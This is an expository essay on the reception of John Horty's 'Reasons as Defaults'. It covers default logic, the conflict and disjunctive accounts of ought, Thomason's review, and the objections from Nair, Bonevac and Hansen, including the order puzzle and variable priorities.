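# Critical reception of John Horty's Reasons as Defaults

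## Horty's theory of reasons and the reviews of the book

In his book *Reasons as Defaults* (2012), John Horty, a philosopher and logician at the University of Maryland, gives an account of how reasons, some of them conflicting, together settle what a person ought to do or believe. A reason is a consideration that counts in favor of an act or a belief. For example, having made a promise is a reason to keep it, and tracks beside the garbage are a reason to believe that raccoons have been there. Horty's account uses default logic, a logic of rules with exceptions that the computer scientist Raymond Reiter introduced in 1980. Horty had set out an earlier version in a 2007 article of the same title, where he applied it to Jonathan Dancy's case for an extreme particularism, the view that morality does not rest on general principles.

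Many ethicists answer Horty's question with the metaphor of weight, on which the heavier side wins when reasons conflict. Suppose someone has arranged to meet Emma for lunch and on the way finds a friend, Max, drowning in a canal. The reason to rescue Max outweighs the reason to go to lunch. In their chapter *The Logic of Reasons* (Nair and Horty 2014), Horty and his critic Shyam Nair accept this verdict but think the metaphor explains little in more complicated cases. Weighing is needed only between options that exclude each other, and whether they do may itself depend on reasons, such as evidence that a tram would still get the rescuer to lunch. That question has to be settled first. A person who decided that he ought to do both, and then inferred that both must be possible because "ought" implies "can", would be engaging in wishful thinking. Reasons also interact in ways other than weighing.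 News that a witness is unreliable removes a reason to believe her without supplying any reason to believe the opposite. So even a defender of weighing needs to explain which steps come in which order, and Horty's logic is meant to provide that explanation.

### Facts, defaults and priorities

In ordinary deductive logic, a new premise never cancels an old conclusion, but in everyday reasoning it can. Most people who are told that Tweety is a bird conclude that Tweety can fly, then withdraw that conclusion when they learn that Tweety is also a penguin. Logics that allow this are called nonmonotonic. Default logic is a nonmonotonic logic that adds defaults to the ordinary rules of inference. Defaults are rules of the form "if X, then normally Y", written X → Y.

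A theory in Horty's sense consists of a set W of facts, a set D of defaults, and a priority ordering on the defaults. Horty's talk slides, *Developing Default Logic as a Theory of Reasons*, list several sources of priority. One default may be more specific than another, as the rule about penguins is more specific than the rule about birds, or it may rest on a more reliable source or a higher authority. The ordering is partial, so two defaults can be unranked relative to each other. In the basic theory the priorities are given, though Horty later lets people reason about them too.

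The next notion is a scenario, which is any selection S of the defaults. It represents the rules that a reasoner has decided to rely on. Most selections are bad ones, and Horty picks out the good ones with four definitions. Write Conc(S) for the conclusions of the defaults in S, and ⊢ for "logically entails". Then a default X → Y is

- triggered in S if W ∪ Conc(S) ⊢ X, that is, if its premise follows from the facts and the conclusions already accepted;
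- conflicted in S if W ∪ Conc(S) ⊢ ¬Y, that is, if what the reasoner already accepts rules its conclusion out;
- defeated in S if some default of higher priority is triggered in S and has a conclusion that entails ¬Y;
- binding in S if it is triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated.

A scenario is stable when it contains exactly the defaults that are binding in it. Someone who relies on those defaults, and then checks which defaults he should rely on given everything he now accepts, arrives at the same set.

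A proper scenario is a set of defaults that a reasoner can coherently accept together. Stability is almost enough to make a scenario proper, but it allows circular support. If there are no facts and the only default is A → A, the scenario containing that default is stable because accepting A triggers the rule that yields A, but nobody should come to believe A that way. Horty therefore also requires that the support for a proper scenario be grounded in the facts. An extension is a set of beliefs that an ideal reasoner might settle on, consisting of everything that follows logically from the facts together with the conclusions of one proper scenario.

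The standard test case is Reiter's "Nixon Diamond". The facts are that Nixon is a Quaker and a Republican. One default runs from being a Quaker to being a pacifist, the other from being a Republican to not being a pacifist. There are four scenarios, and the definitions give these results:

| Defaults relied on | Binding defaults if neither has priority | Binding defaults if the Quaker default has priority |
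|---|---|---|
| Neither | Both | Quaker |
| Quaker | Quaker | Quaker |
| Republican | Republican | Neither |
| Both | Neither | Neither |

A scenario is stable where the first column matches the column for the case in hand. With no priority between the defaults, two rows match, so there are two extensions, one in which Nixon is a pacifist and one in which he is not. The scenario that relies on both defaults is not stable because their conclusions contradict each other, so both defaults are conflicted. When the Quaker default has priority, the scenario that relies on the Republican default alone is no longer stable. The Quaker default is still triggered there, since Nixon is a Quaker in every scenario, and it defeats the Republican default. This leaves one extension, in which Nixon is a pacifist.

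Some default theories have no extension. For example, one default may yield A unconditionally while a stronger default, A → ¬A, yields ¬A once A is accepted. Accepting A triggers the stronger default, which defeats the first, but dropping A removes that trigger, so no selection of defaults is stable. Horty mentions several repairs, including banning such vicious cycles and loosening the definition of proper scenarios, but he also considers it reasonable to accept that some theories have no extension.

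Horty defines a reason as the premise of a triggered default. Nixon's being a Quaker is a reason to conclude that he is a pacifist. His being a Republican is a reason to conclude the opposite, and it remains one even when the Quaker default has priority, because a defeated default is still triggered. This matters for the comparison with weighing, where an outweighed reason is still a reason. In his review of *Reasons as Defaults*, Thomason (2012) blurs the point slightly by describing reasons as the premises of "used" defaults. A defeated default is not used to reach any conclusion, but its premise is still a reason on Horty's definition.

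### Two accounts of ought

When there are several extensions, a reasoner needs some further way to decide what follows. The reasoner could pick one extension arbitrarily, give some standing to whatever appears in at least one, or accept only what appears in all of them. Taken literally, the second option is hopeless for belief because people would believe both that Nixon is a pacifist and that he isn't, which Horty calls "crazy". Horty thinks it is a serious option for oughts, so the book develops two logics of ought.

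Suppose someone has promised to meet Emma at noon and has also promised to meet Sam at noon across town. Each promise triggers a default, neither default has priority, and he cannot keep both appointments. There are two proper scenarios, one for each promise, and each generates an extension. On the conflict account, a person ought to do whatever some extension contains. So he ought to meet Emma and he ought to meet Sam. He also ought not to meet Sam, because meeting Emma rules that out. He has no obligation to meet both, since no extension contains that. On the disjunctive account, a person ought to do only what every extension contains. So he ought to meet Emma or Sam, but he has no obligation to meet either one in particular.

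These accounts fit different intuitions about moral conflict. Someone who breaks the promise to Sam may feel that he has failed to do something he ought to have done, and on the conflict account he is right, but on the disjunctive account he has done everything required. Nair and Horty discuss a puzzle that shows the accounts also differ over which inferences are safe. It seems that if a person ought to do something, he ought to do whatever it entails, and that two consistent oughts combine into one. If Smith is legally required to join the military or perform alternative service, and her religion requires her not to join the military, these principles explain why she ought to perform alternative service.

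However, the same principles produce nonsense when applied to conflicting oughts. Suppose someone ought to meet Sam for a drink and also ought not to. The first ought implies that he ought to meet Sam for a drink or throw him into a canal. This is consistent with the second ought, and combining the two implies that he ought to throw Sam into a canal.

Horty's definitions show where this argument fails on each account. On the conflict account, it fails at the step where the oughts combine. "Meet Sam or throw him into a canal" belongs to the extension in which the person meets Sam, "do not meet Sam" belongs to the other, and no extension contains both. Smith's case survives because her two requirements do not conflict and so belong to a single extension. But consistent oughts do not always combine on this account. They do on the disjunctive account, because if every extension contains two statements,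 every extension also contains their conjunction. There the argument fails earlier, because neither of the conflicting oughts holds, so a philosopher who accepts this account has to give up real moral conflicts.

The "every extension" standard also has a difficulty, at least for belief. Horty imagines a man deciding whether to put down a deposit on a yacht, which makes sense only if he will inherit at least half a million dollars. Each of his parents has that much. His brother says that their father's money will go to the brother and their mother's to the man. His sister says that their mother's money will go to her and their father's to the man. Both siblings are reliable, so there are two extensions, and the man inherits half a million in each. Horty doubts that he should put down the deposit, because at least one sibling is wrong and perhaps both are. Yet in other cases it seems perfectly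 acceptable to draw a conclusion that different extensions support in different ways, and Horty leaves open how to tell the cases apart.

The obligation to meet Emma or Sam has the same structure, since each extension supports it through a different promise. But I do not think the same doubt applies to it.

 Two contradictory reports may both be false, whereas both promises were really made.

Both accounts allow an ought with no reason of its own, which many ethicists would reject. Suppose a person has $15 and has promised to lend $5 to a friend tomorrow and to give another $5 to charity. A movie tonight costs $7. It seems that he ought not to see it. The standard views that Nair and Horty review require a matching reason for every ought. Roderick Chisholm held that a person ought to do something if and only if there is an undefeated reason to do it, while Kurt Baier, Gilbert Harman and Mark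 Schroeder held that the reasons in favor must outweigh the reasons against. On either view, the person must have a reason not to see the movie, and that reason would somehow have to derive from the two promises.

Horty's theory does without it. The promises trigger two defaults, one for the loan and one for the donation. Their conclusions go into the single extension together with the facts about money, and it follows by ordinary logic that $10 is committed and the remaining $5 is not enough for the movie. No default has "do not see the movie" as its conclusion, so nothing in the situation is a reason for that conclusion in Horty's sense. In *Reasons as Defaults*, Horty (2012) calls this an "austere" theory of reasons, because the only reasons in it are the premises of triggered defaults. He does not deny that reasons may be logically related, only that anyone needs such relations to explain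 how reasons support conclusions. Nair disputes this claim in *Conflicting Reasons, Unconflicting 'Ought's*.

### The reviews

*Ethics* published a review of the book in 2012. Paul Saka reviewed it in *Analysis* in 2014, and Stephen Finlay in *The Philosophical Review* in 2015. Richmond Thomason, a philosopher and logician at the University of Michigan, reviewed it for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*. He admires the book mainly because he thinks the formal theory makes the philosophy better.

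Thomason's chief example is Horty's critique of David Brink, who has written on moral conflict. Horty builds a formal model of Brink's view, compares it with his own theory, and finds cases in which Brink's account does not deliver the conclusions it should. Thomason thinks this problem would have been nearly impossible to see informally. He says a logician could have found it by trying to prove the two theories equivalent and noticing where the proof breaks down, or by running a theory through a set of test cases while developing it.

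Horty's criticism of Brink is good evidence that formalizing a view helps find mistakes in it, but weaker evidence for defaults in particular, since another precise theory of reasons might have exposed the same flaw. Horty also built the model of Brink's view himself, so the criticism applies to Brink only if the model captures what he meant. If it doesn't, a defender of Brink can at least point to the exact clause that misrepresents him, which is harder to do when both sides rely on metaphors about weight.

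Thomason finds a similar benefit in the treatment of skepticism. A cautious reasoner, who refuses to use defaults below some level of confidence, can reach conclusions that a bolder one rejects, rather than simply believing less. Suppose there is a shaky report that Tweety, a bird, is a penguin. The bold reasoner accepts it, applies the strong default about penguins, and concludes that Tweety cannot fly. The cautious reasoner ignores the report, is left with the default about birds, and concludes that Tweety can fly.

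Thomason's reservations concern what comes before and after the logic. An agent must acquire defaults before reasoning with them. Legislators can write them into regulations, but an individual must learn them, and Thomason doubts that anyone knows how this works. There are good models of how people learn probabilities, but defaults are not probabilities, not even very high ones. If a child who accepts that birds fly meets a penguin, she should keep the default and record an exception. If she accepts that animals with four legs bark, and then meets a cat, a cow and a horse, she should drop it. Thomason suspects that nobody has even the beginnings of a good theory of what distinguishes evidence against a default from a mere exception to it.

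Horty can reply with a point he makes with Nair, that a logic of reasons need not determine which reasons there are, just as standard logic need not determine which propositions are true. That seems right as far as it goes, and Thomason presents the problem as a complexity to be faced in extending the theory rather than an error in it. Still, the problem limits what the theory can explain. The verdict in the Nixon case depends entirely on the defaults and priorities chosen. Someone who disagrees with the verdict can change the input, and the logic gives no grounds for preferring one input to another. Thomason states the problem for factual defaults. Moral defaults would need separate treatment, because a broken promise is no evidence against the rule that people should keep their promises.

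Thomason's other reservation is that defaults yield oughts, but to act, an agent also needs goals, plans and intentions. Goals involve desires as well as norms. Desires resemble defaults in that they can conflict and have exceptions, but they also have to interact with beliefs about what is feasible and norms about what is permissible. Thomason does not think this interaction is well understood. Even if planning works somewhat like default logic and produces several coherent plans, as a default theory can produce several extensions, the agent still has to choose one, and some will be better than others.

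Neither account of ought helps with this. Suppose a traveler can reach the airport by taking the early train with a small bag or a later taxi with a large one. The disjunctive account keeps only what the plans have in common, which here is little more than packing a bag and getting to the airport. Nobody can carry that out as it stands, and Thomason points out that the common part of several plans is unlikely to be a coherent plan. On the conflict account, the traveler ought to take the train and also ought to take the taxi, so he still has no basis for choosing between them.

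The objection shows that a logic of ought is not yet a theory of deliberation, but not that either account is mistaken about what people ought to do. It may be true that a person ought to keep each of two incompatible promises, even though this does not tell him where to be at noon. Horty's remaining option, picking one proper scenario arbitrarily, comes closer to what an agent needs because it gives a result specific enough to act on. Horty calls this option sensible but hard to codify as a relation of logical consequence. It would work well enough for the two promises, where nothing favors either one. But the traveler may have good grounds for preferring the train and needs a way to apply those grounds to whole plans, which a priority ordering on single defaults does not by itself provide.

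## Shyam Nair on how conflicting reasons settle what we ought to do

Thomason's reservations don't rule out either of Horty's accounts of ought. In *Conflicting Reasons, Unconflicting 'Ought's* (*Philosophical Studies*, online 2015, print 2016), Nair examines the earlier step from reasons to oughts. He accepts the popular view that reasons explain what people ought to do, but argues that conflicts between reasons make it surprisingly hard to say how. In his answer, he uses much of Horty's formal system but not the austere theory of reasons that came with it.

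Nair discusses the reasons a person has because of the facts, whatever she believes about them, and what she ought to do all things considered. He assumes throughout that such oughts never conflict, so he sets aside Horty's conflict account.

### From two conflicting reasons to a reason for anything

Suppose the speed limit is fifty miles per hour, so that drivers have a reason to drive slower than fifty. It seems to follow that they have a reason to drive slower than a hundred. Or take Smith again, whose country requires her to fight or perform alternative service and whose religion requires her not to fight. She seems to have a reason to perform alternative service. But no law mentions a hundred miles per hour, and neither Smith's country nor her religion requires alternative service in particular. Two principles would explain where these further reasons come from:

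- Single Reason Closure: whenever there is a reason for an act, there is also a reason for anything that doing the act involves.
- Consistent Reasons Agglomeration: whenever there are reasons for two acts that a person can do together, there is also a reason to do the two together.

Closure is enough for the speed limit case, but Smith's case also needs agglomeration. Agglomeration combines her reason to fight or serve with her reason not to fight into a single reason to do both. Doing both requires serving, so closure gives her a reason to serve.

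The matching principles for oughts led to the conclusion that someone ought to throw Sam into a canal. Nair shows that the principles for reasons do no better:

1. Someone has a reason to meet Sam for a drink.
2. The same person has a reason not to meet him.
3. Meeting Sam involves meeting Sam or torturing a kitten, so by closure there is a reason to meet Sam or torture a kitten.
4. A person can do what (2) and (3) recommend together, so by agglomeration there is a reason to meet Sam or torture a kitten, and also not meet Sam.
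5. Doing that involves torturing a kitten, so by closure there is a reason to torture a kitten.

The problem generalizes beyond the example of Sam and the kitten. Suppose a person has reasons for two acts, A and B, that she cannot do together, and let C be anything she can do. Doing B involves not doing A, so by closure she has a reason for not-A. Closure also takes her from the reason for A to a reason for "A or C", and from the reason for not-A to a reason for "not-A or C". C must be compatible either with A or with not-A. If it is compatible with A, agglomeration combines "not-A or C" with A, and she has a reason for C. If it is compatible with not-A, combining "A or C" with not-A also gives her a reason for C. A single conflict therefore gives her a reason to do anything she can do.

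Philosophers can avoid this problem for oughts by denying that oughts conflict, but nobody can deny that reasons do, so we must reject one of the two principles. It is hard to do that and still explain the speed limit and Smith examples.

Horty does not have to do this. In a joint chapter drafted in 2014 and published in 2018 in a volume edited by Daniel Star, Nair and Horty present the same problem and point out that theories like Horty's avoid it because they posit no logical relations among reasons. In Horty's theory the derivation stops at step 3, because no default has "meet Sam or torture a kitten" as its conclusion. The chapter is the nearest thing to a reply from Horty, but he and Nair do not argue there that everyone should follow him. They say that writers who need relations among reasons will have to work them out, mention Nair's attempt, and describe the field as wide open.

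Horty's solution also removes the reason to drive slower than a hundred, but this is less serious than it sounds. Drivers still ought to drive slower than a hundred, because that follows from driving slower than fifty within the extension. The speed limit can also defeat a weaker reason to drive at a hundred and twenty without being a reason to drive slower than a hundred, because driving slower than fifty rules out driving at a hundred and twenty. Entailment between conclusions therefore gives many of the results that closure between reasons would give.

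### Oughts without reasons of their own

Nair's second problem is a tension between three claims:

- Reasons can conflict.
- Oughts cannot conflict.
- If a person ought to do something, part of the explanation is that there is a reason to do that very thing.

Almost everyone who thinks reasons explain oughts accepts the third claim. Nair knows of only three exceptions: Horty, the deontic logician Lou Goble and the ethicist Douglas Portmore. He knows of no published argument for the claim, so he gives one. It seems that whenever a person ought to do something, there is a reason to do it, and the third claim explains why. The obvious alternative explanations are that the ought creates the reason, which reverses the order of explanation, or that the goodness of the act explains both, which brings in a further theory about what reasons are.

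To see the tension, suppose Mary has promised to meet Jeff for breakfast downtown and has also promised to meet Scott for breakfast by the beach. The promises are equally important, and the places are too far apart for her to keep both. If oughts cannot conflict, it can't be true both that she ought to meet Jeff and that she ought to meet Scott. But if she ate at home, she would fail to do something she ought to do. The natural verdict is that she ought to meet Jeff or Scott. By the third claim, there must then be a reason to meet Jeff or Scott, and closure allows us to derive one from either promise. Nair credits Horty with noticing this difficulty in 2003, as an objection to Brink's view in particular.

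A second case shows that closure is not enough. Sally has promised to meet Tom for lunch, Jack for coffee and Ann for dinner. She has time for any two of these but not all three, and the promises are equally important. It seems she ought to keep at least two. Closure can turn her reason to meet Tom into a reason to meet Tom or Jack or Ann, but that is only a reason to keep at least one promise. Deriving a reason to keep two first requires a reason to meet both Tom and Jack, and agglomeration is the obvious source. But closure and agglomeration together are what produced a reason to torture a kitten.

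### Basic and derivative reasons

Nair's solution divides reasons much as we divide goods. Pleasure may be good in itself, while eating ice cream is good only because it causes pleasure. Similarly, a derivative reason exists because of its relation to other reasons, and a basic reason, which he calls "non-derivative", does not. He keeps closure but restricts agglomeration to basic reasons. This follows a pattern he finds in several logics of conflicting oughts, which avoid the explosion by combining only a privileged class of oughts.

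The definitions use sets of acts. Take the acts for which a person has basic reasons, and collect as many as she can do together. A set of this kind is most inclusive if no further act of the same sort could join it without making the whole impossible. A basic reason is undefeated if there is no better basic reason for an incompatible act. Then:

- there is a derivative reason to do A if doing everything in *some* most inclusive set of acts supported by basic reasons involves doing A;
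- a person ought to do A if doing everything in *any* most inclusive set of acts supported by undefeated basic reasons involves doing A, whichever set she picks.

In the formal version, sentences stand for acts, entailment stands for involvement, and the most inclusive sets are maximal consistent sets of sentences.

Mary has two most inclusive sets, one containing only the breakfast with Jeff and the other only the breakfast with Scott. Either one involves meeting Jeff or Scott, so she ought to do that, and there is also a derivative reason to do it. Sally has three sets, one for each pair of meetings, and the definitions give these results:

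| Act | Is there a reason to do it? | Ought Sally to do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Meet Tom | Yes, a basic one | No |
| Meet Tom and Jack | Yes, a derivative one | No |
| Meet at least two of the three | Yes, a derivative one | Yes |
| Meet all three | No | No |

Nair's account also avoids the conclusion that there is a reason to torture a kitten. There is still a reason to meet Sam or torture a kitten, but it is derivative, so it can't be combined with the reason not to meet Sam. Smith's two reasons are both basic and are compatible with each other, so they combine to give her a reason to serve.

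Nair gives up the third claim. On his view, Mary's basic reasons to meet Jeff and to meet Scott together explain both why she ought to meet Jeff or Scott and why there is a derivative reason to do so. The ought and the derivative reason therefore have what he calls a "common cause". He can still say that whenever a person ought to do something, there is a reason to do it, because any set of acts supported by undefeated basic reasons is part of some most inclusive set of acts supported by basic reasons, and the larger set involves whatever the smaller one does.

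### Is austerity a cost?

Nair's formal system is a simplified version of Horty's. He represents what each basic reason favors but not what the reason is, so his defaults have no premises. He also leaves out undercutting and the joint force of several reasons, though he says the full system could handle them. His rule for oughts is recognizably Horty's disjunctive account, with most inclusive sets in place of extensions. In cases like Mary's and Sally's, the two theories agree about what people ought to do.

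Horty holds that the premises of triggered defaults are the only reasons, but Nair treats the corresponding items in his system as basic reasons and accepts that there are others. On Horty's view, Mary ought to meet Jeff or Scott even though nothing is a reason to do that. Nair considers this a drawback and offers his reinterpretation as an amendment that removes it. Under the same amendment, there is a reason not to see the movie in the case of the $15 and the two promises.

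How serious this drawback is depends on what derivative reasons contribute. They contribute nothing to Nair's explanation of what people ought to do, and he says himself that appeal to them is "in no way essential" to explaining it. This is close to Horty's own defense of austerity. Nair had already sketched the case for austerity in *Consequences of Reasoning with Conflicting Obligations*, a 2014 article in *Mind*. His example was a promise to meet Sally for lunch, which explains why someone ought to meet Sally or Bill, though people do not usually think of it as a reason to meet Sally or Bill. He offered this to introduce Horty's framework, not as a conclusive argument.

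The remaining objection is that Horty's theory departs from the way people talk. A man told that he ought not to see a movie may ask for a reason, and "you have promised the money to other people" sounds like one. Horty can reply that the promises are reasons to lend and to donate, and that they do explain why the man ought not to see the movie. Someone who finds that answer incomplete can add Nair's derivative reasons to Horty's theory without changing any of its verdicts about what people ought to do. Derivative reasons would matter more if they had some further use, and Nair later gives them one in his account of how several reasons add up.

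Applying Nair's theory also requires specifying which reasons are basic. "Fight or serve" and "meet Sam or torture a kitten" have the same logical form, and the solution works only because the first is what a law requires, while the second follows from something else. Nair leaves it to moral philosophy to say which reasons are basic, and admits that the choice affects the results. If the only basic reason about promises were a reason to keep all of them, his theory would not imply that Sally ought to keep two out of three. He thinks this counts against that view of promises. The results of Horty's theory likewise depend on which reasons it starts with.

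The 2014 article considers people who know only what someone ought to do and so cannot tell which reasons are basic. Nair works on behalf of philosophers who accept conflicting oughts, using a simple form of Horty's conflict account. In ordinary logic, a new premise never cancels a conclusion, and a conclusion can serve as a premise for further steps. Nair proves that no logic with both features can endorse the inferences about the speed limit and Smith without letting two conflicting oughts imply that every act ought to be done. He concludes that the inferences are good reasoning but not logically valid, like believing a reliable witness. His rule is to reason as if there were a good reason for whatever ought to be done according to the premises. The rule does not treat conclusions this way, which stops two conflicting oughts from implying every other ought. Nair accepts that the rule goes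 beyond what the premises guarantee, and it can lead to false conclusions. If a person ought to meet Sam and also ought not to, then on the conflict account he ought to meet Sam or throw him into a canal. Someone who learns only this last ought, and that he ought not to meet Sam, will infer that he ought to throw Sam into a canal.

### Objections to closure

Nair's solution keeps closure, which many philosophers reject. One objection to closure generalizes a puzzle that Alf Ross raised about imperatives in 1941. If there is a reason to mail a letter, closure implies there is a reason to mail it or burn it, and this sounds false.

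Nair notes the popular response that the oddity comes from what such a remark would suggest in conversation, and he adds arguments of his own. The inference about the speed limit has the same form as the one about the letter, since it goes from "drive at 49 or 48 or ..." to a longer list that includes 99. Closure also follows from two principles that look harmless. The first is that a reason to do A and B is a reason to do B. The second is that if each of two acts involves the other, a reason for one is a reason for the other. When doing A involves doing B, doing A is equivalent to doing A and B, so a reason to do A is a reason to do B. Finally, he points out that there seems to be a reason not to leave the letter both unmailed and unburned, and avoiding that is the same as mailing it or burning it.

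The argument from two principles seems to me the most useful of these, because it tells a critic exactly what else to reject.

 The intuition about the unmailed and unburned letter will persuade only those who share it.

Another objection is that when the limit is fifty, there can't be a reason to drive slower than a hundred, because one way to do that is to drive at exactly eighty, and there is no reason to drive at exactly eighty and a reason not to. Nair replies that this wrongly assumes a reason to do something is a reason for every way of doing it. Someone who has a reason to drive a friend to the airport may have a reason to clear the snow off the car. One way to clear it is to murder the friend and use his shovel, and there is no reason to do that. The reply works for anyone who agrees that there can be reasons to take steps that do not by themselves achieve the goal. Nair offers no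 argument to those who deny this.

### Reasons that leave a choice

Daniel Bonevac, a philosopher at the University of Texas at Austin, defends a weaker form of the assumption that Nair rejects. He belongs to a group that treats reasons as conditionals with exceptions, an approach close to Horty's and the background to his *Defaulting on Reasons* (2018). In *Free Choice Reasons* (2019), Bonevac argues that both approaches mishandle reasons that leave a choice. Suppose a man has promised someone a horse and owns two, Blackie and Tawny. Horty's default links the promise to giving a horse, so the promise is not a reason to give Blackie. Bonevac thinks it should be, other things being equal. But if Horty adds one default for Blackie and another for Tawny, the promise triggers both. Because the man can give both horses, neither default blocks the other, and the theory implies that he ought to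 give both.

Horty can decline to add the defaults and say that the man ought to give a horse and that giving Blackie is a way of doing so. This again departs from ordinary speech, since "I promised you a horse" sounds like a reason for handing over Blackie. Nair can less easily accept Bonevac's principle, because combining it with closure would mean that a reason to give Blackie yields a reason to give Blackie or the plague, and then, other things being equal, a reason to give the plague.

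Bonevac keeps his principle and rejects closure. On his analysis, a reason for an act implies that someone who does it is, other things being equal, acting reasonably. Giving Blackie would be reasonable and so would giving Tawny, but it need not follow that giving both would be. However, giving Blackie is logically equivalent to giving Blackie with Tawny or Blackie without Tawny. If equivalent descriptions are interchangeable, the analysis again supports giving both. Bonevac prefers to deny the equivalence, which means abandoning classical logic. That is a drastic step to avoid a problem that Horty's theory has only if someone adds the extra defaults.

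Bonevac's other objection applies to Horty's theory as it stands. If a daughter would like a horse, that is a reason for her parent to give her one. If nothing opposes this reason, Horty's theory implies that the parent ought to do so. Bonevac finds this implausible. He thinks a promise creates an obligation because it is a promise, while many other reasons merely make an act reasonable. Nair's definition has the same consequence, since a basic reason with no rival is undefeated. Either theory could be restricted to reasons that create obligations, but it would then need a separate account of the others.

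## Reasoning about which reasons are stronger and which to ignore

Horty and Nair both let a stronger reason defeat a weaker one. What this means is clear when there are two reasons and a given ranking, but logicians disagree about cases with three. Horty also tries to explain how people work out the ranking, and how they can ignore a reason without finding a stronger one against it.

### Three orders for the winter

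Horty discusses a case known as the order puzzle in *Defaults with priorities* (2007), an article that preceded the book. Corporal O'Reilly receives three orders. A Captain orders him to turn on the heating during the winter. A Major, who outranks the Captain, orders him to keep the window shut during the winter. A Colonel, who outranks both, orders him to open the window whenever the heating is on.

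One method is to apply the strongest available order at each step. The Colonel's order is not available at first, because nothing yet requires the heating to be on. O'Reilly therefore starts with the Major's order and decides that the window should be shut, then adds the Captain's order and decides to turn on the heating. This triggers the Colonel's order, but O'Reilly ignores it because it conflicts with what he has already accepted, even though the Colonel is the highest-ranking officer.

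Horty's definition avoids this because it tests whole scenarios. If O'Reilly relies on the Captain's and the Major's orders, the heating will be on, so the Colonel's order is triggered and defeats the Major's, which makes the scenario unstable. If he relies on the Captain's and the Colonel's orders, nothing defeats either of them, since nobody has ordered him to leave the heating off. This is the only proper scenario, so he ought to turn on the heating and open the window.

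The deontic logician Jörg Hansen (2007), in *Prioritized Conditional Imperatives*, rejects both results. His own system goes down the ranking and accepts each order that O'Reilly can obey together with those already accepted. O'Reilly obeys a conditional order as long as he doesn't violate it, even if its condition is never met. He can obey both the Colonel and the Major by leaving the heating off, so Hansen accepts their orders and drops the Captain's.

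| Method | Heating | Window | Order set aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest available order first | On | Shut | Colonel's |
| Horty's definition | On | Open | Major's |
| Hansen's system | No duty to turn it on | Shut | Captain's |

Horty defends his result by supposing that O'Reilly will face a court-martial for disobeying any order unless obeying it would have meant disobeying an officer of equal or higher rank. If O'Reilly turns on the heating and opens the window, he disobeys only the Major, and he has an excuse because obeying the Major would have meant disobeying the Colonel. Hansen replies that those two orders came into conflict only because O'Reilly turned on the heating. O'Reilly also has an excuse if he leaves the heating off, because obeying the Captain would have forced him to disobey one of the Captain's superiors. The court-martial test therefore does not favor Horty's result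 over Hansen's.

Hansen's better evidence is how the Captain's order affects the Major's. On Horty's theory, O'Reilly ought to keep the window shut without the Captain's order, but adding that order releases him from the Major's, even though the Captain's order ranks lowest and does not mention the window. Hansen also gives a moral version of the case. A pacifist has an ideal of not fighting but accepts a stronger requirement to defend himself if attacked. A friend asks him to provoke a man who will then attack. By Horty's reasoning, he should provoke the man and fight him. Hansen thinks the pacifist would rightly feel guilty afterwards, because he caused the situation in which he had to violate his ideal.

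The version about belief is even harder for Horty. Someone firmly believes that lightning never strikes people in cars. The coroner reports that lightning struck a man, and a less reliable neighbor says that the man must have been drinking and driving. These three claims have the same structure as the three orders. Horty's definition therefore implies that the man was in a car and was not struck by lightning, so the neighbor's guess overrides the coroner's report. Hansen sensibly concludes that the neighbor is wrong.

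Orders are less clear, because people do not generally have to avoid the conditions under which an order applies. Hansen points out that an order to show a driver's license if the police stop you is not an order to avoid the police if you have no license. Yet in O'Reilly's case, Hansen's system lets two orders about the window cancel an order about the heating. The pacifist case supports this result, but someone who thinks the Captain's order stands until an officer countermands it can still accept Horty's result.

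Hansen's other objection concerns theories with no extension. Suppose your friends ask you to go out without a scarf, your doctor's higher-ranking order is to wear a scarf if you go out, and your aunt asks you to write her a letter. Accepting your friends' request triggers the doctor's order, which then defeats the request. This is one of Horty's vicious cycles, so there is no extension, and on his conflict account you have no obligations at all, even to write the letter. His disjunctive account, taken literally, makes everything obligatory, because no extension leaves anything out. Horty suggests we might simply accept such cases, but this has a serious drawback, since two clashing rules can upset unrelated obligations. Hansen's system rejects the friends' request and keeps the other two.

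### Doubts about defeat

According to Thomason, the definition of extensions in the first chapter of *Reasons as Defaults* is provisional. In the last chapter, "Problems with Priorities", Horty considers refining the concept of defeat and controlling the order in which defaults apply.

One reason to refine the basic definition of defeat is that it compares defaults one at a time. Suppose the man with $15, who has promised to lend $5 and to give $5 to charity, also has a weak reason to see the $7 movie. Keeping either promise alone would leave him enough for the ticket, so neither defeats his reason to see the movie. In one proper scenario, then, he lends the $5, sees the movie and gives nothing to charity. The earlier result, that he ought not to see the movie, depended on his having no reason to see it. An obvious repair is to let several stronger defaults together defeat a weaker one.

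Horty also discusses reinstatement, the question of whether a defeated reason counts again once something defeats its defeater. Suppose the Captain orders O'Reilly to spend the afternoon peeling potatoes in the kitchen, the Major orders him to spend it guarding the gate, and the Colonel orders everyone to stay away from the gate. It seems obvious that O'Reilly should peel potatoes, but on the basic definition he has no duty to be in the kitchen. A defeated default is still triggered, and any triggered default can defeat a weaker one, so the Major's order still defeats the Captain's.

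Reinstating every such reason would also be a mistake, and Horty had already criticized reinstatement as a general principle in a 2001 article. Suppose the Captain orders a lantern lit, the Major later orders "no lights and no noise", and the Colonel orders a bugle call. The Colonel's order defeats the Major's, but it hardly reinstates the Captain's. A defender could split the Major's order into two defaults, one about lights and one about noise, so that the Colonel's order defeats only the second. The lantern order would then stay defeated, but the result would depend on how someone divides a command into rules.

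### Working out the ranking

The examples so far take the ranking of reasons as given, but Nair and Horty point out that people often argue about it. Most people trust a meteorologist who says it will rain over a passer-by who says it will not, and they can give reasons for doing so if challenged. Legal disputes often depend on explicit arguments about which consideration should prevail. John Pollock, an epistemologist who developed the other main formal theory of reasons, treated the strength of a reason as fixed, whereas Horty uses techniques from research on artificial intelligence and law to treat it as a conclusion people can reach by reasoning.

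In a variable priority theory, there are facts and defaults but no separate ranking. Horty gives each default a name, so that a statement such as d₂ < d₁, meaning that d₁ is stronger than d₂, can be a fact or the conclusion of a default. He adds to the facts that no two defaults are each stronger than the other, and that if one default is stronger than a second and the second is stronger than a third, the first is stronger than the third. Testing a scenario S then takes two steps:

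1. Find the ranking that S supports. One default is stronger than another according to S if this follows from the facts and the conclusions of the defaults in S.
2. Keep that ranking fixed and apply the earlier definitions to see whether S is proper.

Horty illustrates this by adding three defaults to the Nixon case. Let d₁ be the default about Quakers and d₂ the default about Republicans. Suppose a friend of Nixon's says that religion influences him more than party does, and a journalist says the reverse. The friend's opinion supports d₂ < d₁ through a default d₃, and the journalist's supports d₁ < d₂ through a default d₄. A third default, d₅, supports d₄ < d₃ because the friend knows Nixon better.

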